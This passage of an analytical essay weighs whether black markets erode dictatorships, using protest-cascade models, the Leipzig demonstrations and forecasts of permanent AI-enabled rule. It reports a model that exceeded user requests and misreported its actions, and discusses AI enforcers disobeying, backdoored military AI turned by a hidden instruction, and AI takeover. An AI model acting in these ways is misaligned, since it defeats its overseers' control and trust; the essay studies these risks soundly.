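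A third possibility is that the police turned traders against the government by arresting them. The survey provides some support. Refugees whom the political police had detained were more likely to report joking and complaining. Among those who had been locked up, the few who first got formal legal proceedings thought better of the regime than the rest. If harsh treatment explains much of the link between trading and dissent, a crackdown on markets could create more opponents than the markets themselves.

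Haggard and Noland adjusted for the refugees' unusual mix of regions and occupations and estimated that the whole population would rate the regime's performance no higher than 30 out of 100. If these refugees left because they hated the regime more than those who stayed, the adjustment can't correct for that. The survey is also old, and it would be hard to repeat with recent refugees because only 224 reached the South in 2025, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* (2026).

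### How one person can start a crowd

The refugees' answers raise the question of why, if so many people disliked the government, so few did anything about it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) starts from the fact that people often hide their real opinion and claim to hold the approved one, which he calls preference falsification.

In his model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the reward or punishment for taking a side, which depends on how many others take it, and the discomfort of lying about what she believes. She ignores the benefits of a better government because she will get them whether or not she joins the opposition, and her joining would do very little to bring them about. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of opposition she must expect before she will join it openly.

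Consider a village of ten people, with invented thresholds. The numbers show how many others must already be protesting before each person joins.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold after B changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first, A protests alone. B and C would each join two protesters, but there is only one, so everyone else stays home and A looks eccentric. Now suppose a bad week makes B willing to join a single protester. B goes out, which makes two, so C joins. That makes three, which is enough for D, and so on until all ten are protesting. Only B's threshold has changed, lowering the average from 4.6 to 4.5.

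An observer who knew the average almost exactly therefore could not predict what was about to happen. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a larger version of this result by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who drew groups of 100 people at random from the same population. Small differences in the groups' thresholds made protests stall at very different sizes.

Hidden trade could raise or lower a person's threshold for open dissent. A trader might be braver because she has her own income and does not need her state job. She might also be more cautious, because she has a stall to lose and a policeman knows about her dollars. The erosion view depends on the first effect being larger and the safety-valve view on the second, but nobody has measured either effect.

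The model also explains why foreign news can spread through markets without causing a revolt. Suppose South Korean films convince all ten villagers that their government is dreadful. If B and C are still too frightened to protest until two others do, A protests alone. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal's remark that "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry".

If thresholds are hidden, revolutions should surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. His main opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, publicly predicted the monarchy's collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the shah would survive. Kuran adds that a revolution brings so many old grievances into the open that almost any theory of its causes will seem to fit. This is a good reason to doubt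 claims that black markets brought down communism, since traders had many grievances that historians could cite as causes.

The theory has a similar weakness. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it explains why a revolution was a surprise much better than it predicts the next one. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the theory in computer simulations. Sweeping cascades were possible but rare, and how much people knew about the wider society mattered. The simulations show that the mechanism can produce cascades, but they don't establish that it did so in 1989.

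### The Leipzig demonstrations

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied a related idea to 42 mass demonstrations held on Mondays in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In the village example, people join because a crowd makes protest safer, whereas Lohmann emphasises what other people learn from the crowd. She interprets the demonstrations as an informational cascade, in which each one made public some of what people had privately known about how bad the regime was.

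In her theory, the size of a crowd matters mainly in comparison with what people expected. If they expect 5,000 protesters and 20,000 come, they learn that discontent is wider than they thought. If they expect 50,000 and 20,000 come, they may conclude that the movement is fading. A crowd full of ordinary shop assistants and engineers also reveals more than a crowd of committed dissidents, because everyone already knows that the dissidents dislike the government. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, 70,000 people came, far more than local officials had expected.

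Both theories help explain why the protests grew so suddenly, but neither implies that a large crowd will win. In January 2026, Iran's government put down a much larger uprising by shooting people.

Black-market trade is a very poor signal of discontent in Lohmann's sense. A man who marches through Leipzig gains nothing for himself and takes a serious risk, so his neighbours can infer that he is angry. If he buys an exhaust pipe under the counter, they can infer only that his car is broken, because loyal party members buy them too. Even if everyone knows that everyone else trades illegally, they learn almost nothing from it about who would join a protest.

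### Reading private messages

The police face the same difficulty when they try to infer opinions from behaviour. In one of Kuran's diagrams, everyone publicly supports the government, and no rise in the opposition's expected strength could start a revolution. In another, everyone also supports it publicly, but the whole population would switch sides if people came to believe that slightly more than a fifth of them had already switched. The police could have a perfect record of everyone's conduct in both societies, from cameras and payment data, and still be unable to tell them apart.

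AI that read private messages could do better, because people tell their friends things they would never say at work. It might even find the people a protest depends on. In the village, the police could stop the protest at three people by keeping D at home, because E needs to see four. They would not have to arrest A. A real city has thousands of people like D, so the police would have to detain many more of them, but they would at least know whom to detain first.

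The government could also keep what it learned to itself. *Now out of Never* (1991), a later article by Kuran, describes an official bulletin on public opinion in communist Czechoslovakia. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Software that summarised everyone's messages would give the leadership a much more detailed bulletin, while B and C would still know nothing about each other.

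The obvious reply, again from the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma," is that people will censor their messages once they believe software reads them. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that rulers can then mistake obedience for support.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in one town dislike the government, and a tenth of them complain about it in messages. In another town of the same size, only 200 dislike it, but they are less afraid and three in ten complain. Software that scans the messages finds 60 complainers in each town, although discontent is three times as common in the first. To tell the towns apart, the government would need to know how frightened people were, and frightened people are unlikely to answer that honestly either.

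This reply has limits, because few people can guard every word for years, and software could compare what someone writes with what they watch, whom they meet and which subjects they suddenly stop mentioning. A government with such software would probably know more about private opinion than the Stasi did. But although the Stasi knew in 1989 that people were fed up, it could not know how many would come out to protest on a particular Monday.

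Better access to people's thoughts may not fully solve that problem. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran writes that East Europeans who hid their opinions misled everyone about the chances of an uprising, "including themselves". B may not know what she would do if she saw a neighbour protesting, because she has never seen one do so. Her answer could also change overnight if she heard that the police had refused to shoot.

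Self-censorship hurts potential dissidents as well as the government. If B stops complaining even to her friends, the police lose a clue about her, but C also loses a chance to learn that B would join her in open dissent.

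## What the record implies for forecasts of permanent dictatorship

Black markets lasted for decades under governments that had banned them, and they seldom turned into open opposition. A dictatorship could therefore last a very long time despite a black market. Forecasts of permanent rule depend mainly on other factors, such as whether rival states survive and whether rulers will still need people to work and fight for them. The history of black markets is good evidence of how much past rulers needed people, but not of most other factors in these forecasts.

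### What the forecasters claim

The economist Bryan Caplan made one of the best-known estimates. In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

80,000 Hours also reprints Caplan's estimates under different conditions. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one independent country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change it much less, to 3 percent if parents stayed free to choose and 10 percent if governments regulated the screening heavily.

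So Caplan's forecast is mostly about world government. If the number of countries could only fall to one or not fall at all, his 5 percent would imply about a 20 percent chance of a single country. He had argued in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that world government matters because a totalitarian state can last only if it keeps finding suitable successors. As long as freer countries exist, contact with them demoralises the people who might take over.

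80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent dictatorship arising in roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent. That figure is the product of three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds.

Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting totalitarianism is closer to the one in an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile than it looks. The profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's 5 percent, on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual, but Caplan's estimate was for a government that lasts a thousand years, which is not perpetual either. The two figures also cover different periods. A risk of 0.3 percent in each of the next ten centuries would add up to about 3 percent, not far from Caplan's 5. This comparison is loose,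 because 80,000 Hours also counts a dictatorship that entrenches itself in one large country, and the risk may be concentrated in the century when advanced AI arrives.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that lock-in is feasible but says little about how likely it is. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

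"AGI and Lock-In" argues that, given AGI, an institution could store a detailed set of values inside AI systems and keep error-corrected copies in many places. If a new situation made the values hard to apply, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it for a ruling. It could also reset its working AI systems often and have other systems check them. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it. It expresses confidence in the storage and the defence, but less confidence that the AI would stay faithful to the values.

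### What a world dictatorship would have to prevent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution "dominant" if nobody can challenge its economic or military power and it can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. They think it could probably stay in power by preventing anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power of similar strength, or settling parts of space outside its control.

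A world government could fail to stop millions of people from selling rice from their kitchens and still rule for a million years, so the survival of black markets would not refute the argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Widespread dissent might not refute it either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a government would probably have little need to control which ideas people spread, because its AI enforcers would stay loyal whatever the public thought.

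A completely secure ruler might leave black markets alone. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to. She does not find this very reassuring, since they might still be spiteful or fanatical. But a permanent dictatorship could be more relaxed about illegal trade than Stalin's was.

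Hidden trade would matter more if it carried dangerous goods. Suppose a government intercepts 95 percent of smuggled shipments. If smugglers send ten shipments, each with an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is about 40 percent. The government can easily tolerate that risk if the shipments contain rice, but less easily if they contain weapons. Smugglers who know how to move rice could also help someone move weapons.

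Even so, a single weapon probably would not be enough to bring down a dominant institution. The institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more worried about hacking, which might cause worldwide damage if one institution ran everything.

Among the historical cases, Pavlenko's construction company came closest to a hidden rival organisation, but the police found only 36 firearms when they raided it. Anyone challenging a world government would need a far larger organisation, which would be much harder to disguise.

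A dominant institution could also watch everyone all the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the bill would be $7 trillion. The price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, so this could become affordable fairly soon. Constant surveillance would probably end most kitchen sales, but the argument for lock-in does not depend on it.

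### Why past rulers needed people

The historical cases are more relevant to why rulers tolerated illegal trade they knew about. Very often they needed the people doing it. North Korea's government gave way in 2009 because it could not feed the country without the markets. Soviet planners overlooked illegal supplies that helped factories meet their targets. Rulers also needed officials to enforce their laws, and North Korea let its police live on bribes because it could not pay them properly.

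*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments' need for people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has restrained them throughout history. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Rulers therefore have to be careful how much they harm the part of the population that their police and soldiers come from.

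Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. North Korea's history fits this pattern in one respect, since its government had to tolerate large private markets only after its outside support ended.

The restraint that came from rulers' need for people had severe limits. The North Korean government needed workers, yet it presided over a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and it has stayed in power since 1948. In the cases here, that need did more to protect illegal trade than to bring rulers down, and tolerating the trade may have made their position safer.

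The Warsaw ghetto shows how little protection black markets give people whom the rulers do not need. Smuggling kept many of the ghetto's inhabitants alive, but only until the German authorities murdered most of them in 1942. The authorities acted on a genocidal ideology, so the case does not imply that every ruler who stops needing people will kill them.

### What AI workers and enforcers would change

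Hadshar explains how AI could end this dependence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is worthwhile, or at least acceptable, but a small group with an AI workforce would not have to. If AI also did the fighting, Hadshar argues, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, because people would have no valuable work to withhold and no way to compel the government.

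The change could begin well before AI does everything. If people produce 90 percent of a state's income and machines produce the rest, a general strike that halves people's output deprives the state of 45 percent of its income, which could easily bring it down. If machines produce 90 percent, the same strike deprives the state of only 5 percent, and it can probably hold out until hunger ends the strike.

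AI labour could also remove the government's reasons for tolerating hidden trade. A North Korean government with enough machines could grow and distribute plenty of food, so few people would need a black market for rice. Or it could decide that it no longer mattered whether people ate. In either case, the government could close the markets without damaging itself.

Less capable automation might not have this effect. A Soviet factory run by robots would still have needed parts that the plan failed to deliver, and somebody would have had to obtain them. AI labour would make illegal suppliers unnecessary only if it also produced the missing goods.

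AI enforcers could also remove a regime's dependence on human officials. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders out of personal conviction. A rice seller could not bribe such officials to look away, and a crowd could not persuade them to change sides.

Obedient enforcers would still need someone to give the order to shoot, and in Leipzig in October 1989 no one did. AI police could have removed any risk that officers would refuse, but they would not have settled the leaders' own doubts. With less reason to fear a mutiny, though, the leaders might have been bolder.

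Kulveit and colleagues do not expect this to be good for dictators in the long run. They mainly worry that people in general will gradually lose influence over governments as AI systems draft and interpret laws and advise politicians. A dictator who relied on AI for every report and decision might keep his title but have very little control. That could still be a form of lock-in.

### Doubts about automated rule

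The most obvious reply is that no economy yet runs without people. 80,000 Hours, which published Hadshar's profile, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that answers 69 years apart make both dates hard to trust. AI has also advanced quickly since the survey, so both may be too late.

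Organisations can also be slow to act on AI findings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government system for detecting tax fraud. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted on its findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for using them. Fraud could therefore go unpunished even if no official took a bribe. Bullock and colleagues still think that AGI could entrench authoritarian rule, and a determined dictator could presumably fix a bad process faster than he could make his officials honest.

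A more serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably obedient. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan because of safety concerns researchers raised in internal tests, according to a report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In those tests, the model could do more than users had asked and then misreport its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

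A ruler would worry about an AI police force that exceeded its orders or filed false reports. Soviet and North Korean officials did both, so an imperfect AI might still be an improvement for him. But if he replaced his whole army with AI, his rule would depend entirely on it, and a model that is safe enough to sell to the public may not be safe enough to run a country's army for centuries.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a good answer to part of this. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than an AI company does. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability. Without competitors, it could spend years testing each system and use slow, expensive methods to check it. It could also accept an AI that shared its values only approximately.

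However, a ruler would have these advantages only after achieving dominance. Until then, he would be competing with countries that might adopt more capable AI sooner, and he might have to give barely tested systems control of weapons. So the danger of disobedience would probably be greatest while he was still seeking dominance. Hadshar notes that fear of AI turning on its owners might make people less willing to use it to seize power.

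The rest of the world can take only limited comfort from that fear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people keep building more powerful AI without solving the problem, disobedient AI may end up in charge, which would be no better for people who wanted to escape permanent rule.

Perfectly obedient AI might still obey the wrong person. Hadshar describes how a company or foreign government could secretly train military AI to be loyal to a small group, or hack into it. A coup using such AI could be more sudden than one that relies on soldiers. A general who wants to overthrow a dictator has to win over many officers, any of whom might report him. But if thousands of AI systems were copies of the same model, a single hidden instruction could turn them all against the dictator at once.

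AI enforcers could therefore make popular revolts rarer and coups by insiders easier. A dictator might lose power sooner, but the dictatorship might continue, since the new ruler would inherit the same machines.

### How long a dictatorship might last

The length of time in a forecast makes an enormous difference. Suppose a dictatorship has the same chance, h, of falling in every year. Its chance of lasting t years is then

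(1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 97% | 93% | 50% |

If AI halved the yearly risk of a dictatorship ending from 2 to 1 percent, many more dictatorships would outlive the people who grew up under them, but hardly any would last a thousand years. The yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07 percent, roughly one-thirtieth of 2 percent, for a dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting that long. It would have to fall to about 1 in 1.4 million for an even chance of lasting a million years.

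The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years. If dictatorships had an illustrative 2 percent risk of losing power each year, about one in five would last that long, so one long-lived regime is little evidence that its methods could work for centuries.

AI might remove some causes of a dictatorship's fall and not others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dictatorship faces a 2 percent yearly risk of collapse, with popular revolt accounting for 0.4 percentage points, foreign powers for another 0.4, and coups, successions and other trouble within the leadership for the remaining 1.2. If AI surveillance ended all popular revolts, the chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 36 to 45 percent. If AI removed every domestic danger, it would rise to 82 percent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 2 percent. To have an even chance of lasting that long,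 the ruler would also have to cut the danger from abroad by more than four-fifths. This is one reason Caplan's estimate depends so heavily on the number of independent countries.

Keeping a dictator alive would probably prolong the dictatorship less than we might expect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, evidently because most lose power in other ways first. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since succession might matter little for the average dictator but a great deal for the few regimes that survive other threats. An AI system that kept pursuing a dead ruler's goals could remove this source of change in a way that longer lives would not.

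The yearly risk might jump when a leader dies, or fall as a new regime gets established. More importantly, nobody knows what the risk would be for a government with AI workers and soldiers.

That uncertainty affects long forecasts far more than short ones. Suppose there is a 98 percent chance that a dictatorship's yearly risk of ending stays at 1 percent, and a 2 percent chance that AI cuts it to 0.01 percent. The chance that a given dictatorship lasts 50 years is still about 61 percent, almost the same as without AI. But its chance of lasting a thousand years rises from about 1 in 23,000 to nearly 2 percent, almost entirely because of the small chance that AI cuts the risk. So even if historians are right about how dictatorships have usually ended, they may not be able to rule out one that lasts a thousand years.

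### Longer rule, centuries of rule and worldwide lock-in

The claim that AI could make dictatorship permanent may refer to any of three forecasts, and the historical cases are more relevant to some than to others.

The most modest forecast is that AI will help dictatorships last longer than they otherwise would. The cases are most useful here because they cover the right length of time and the same kinds of government, and they make this forecast plausible. Police purchases of face recognition seem to have reduced unrest in China, where police were able to trace protesters who had covered their faces. Better monitoring of officials could also help a ruler notice a plot. East Germany's leaders, however, were well informed about their problems and still fell once they could no longer count on force or Soviet support. AI seems likely to prolong some dictatorships, but the cases don't show by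 how many years.

The survival of black markets is not a good reason to reject forecasts of permanent dictatorship. The Soviet Union lasted about 74 years and North Korea has lasted longer, both with a great deal of illegal trade. That trade may well have helped them by supplying goods that the state could not.

The claim that a dictatorship could last for centuries is much stronger. None of the governments in these cases has lasted a century, so the cases show only the obstacles such a dictatorship would have to overcome. As long as rulers need people, they will have to keep their workers fed and their police loyal through many changes of leader, and one serious failure could end their rule. The cases give good reason to doubt that cameras and databases alone would solve this problem. But if AI replaced most workers and enforcers, the conditions that shaped all these governments would no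 longer hold, and their history would be a poor guide.

The cases are least relevant to worldwide lock-in, because each of these governments had foreign countries around it. North Korean traders saved in yuan, East Germans got West German marks from their relatives, and China's underground banks need partners abroad. Under a world government, there would be no foreign currency, no open border, and no richer neighbour for its subjects to compare themselves with. Other hidden trade could continue, since British coupon dealers and Soviet friends exchanging favours did not need foreigners.

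Black-market trade would make little difference to a world government that controlled all the serious weapons. Forecasts of permanent dictatorship depend much more on whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, and whether its AI would stay loyal afterwards. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at only 5 percent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Evidence about military competition and the reliability of AI would improve that estimate far more than better evidence about black markets.
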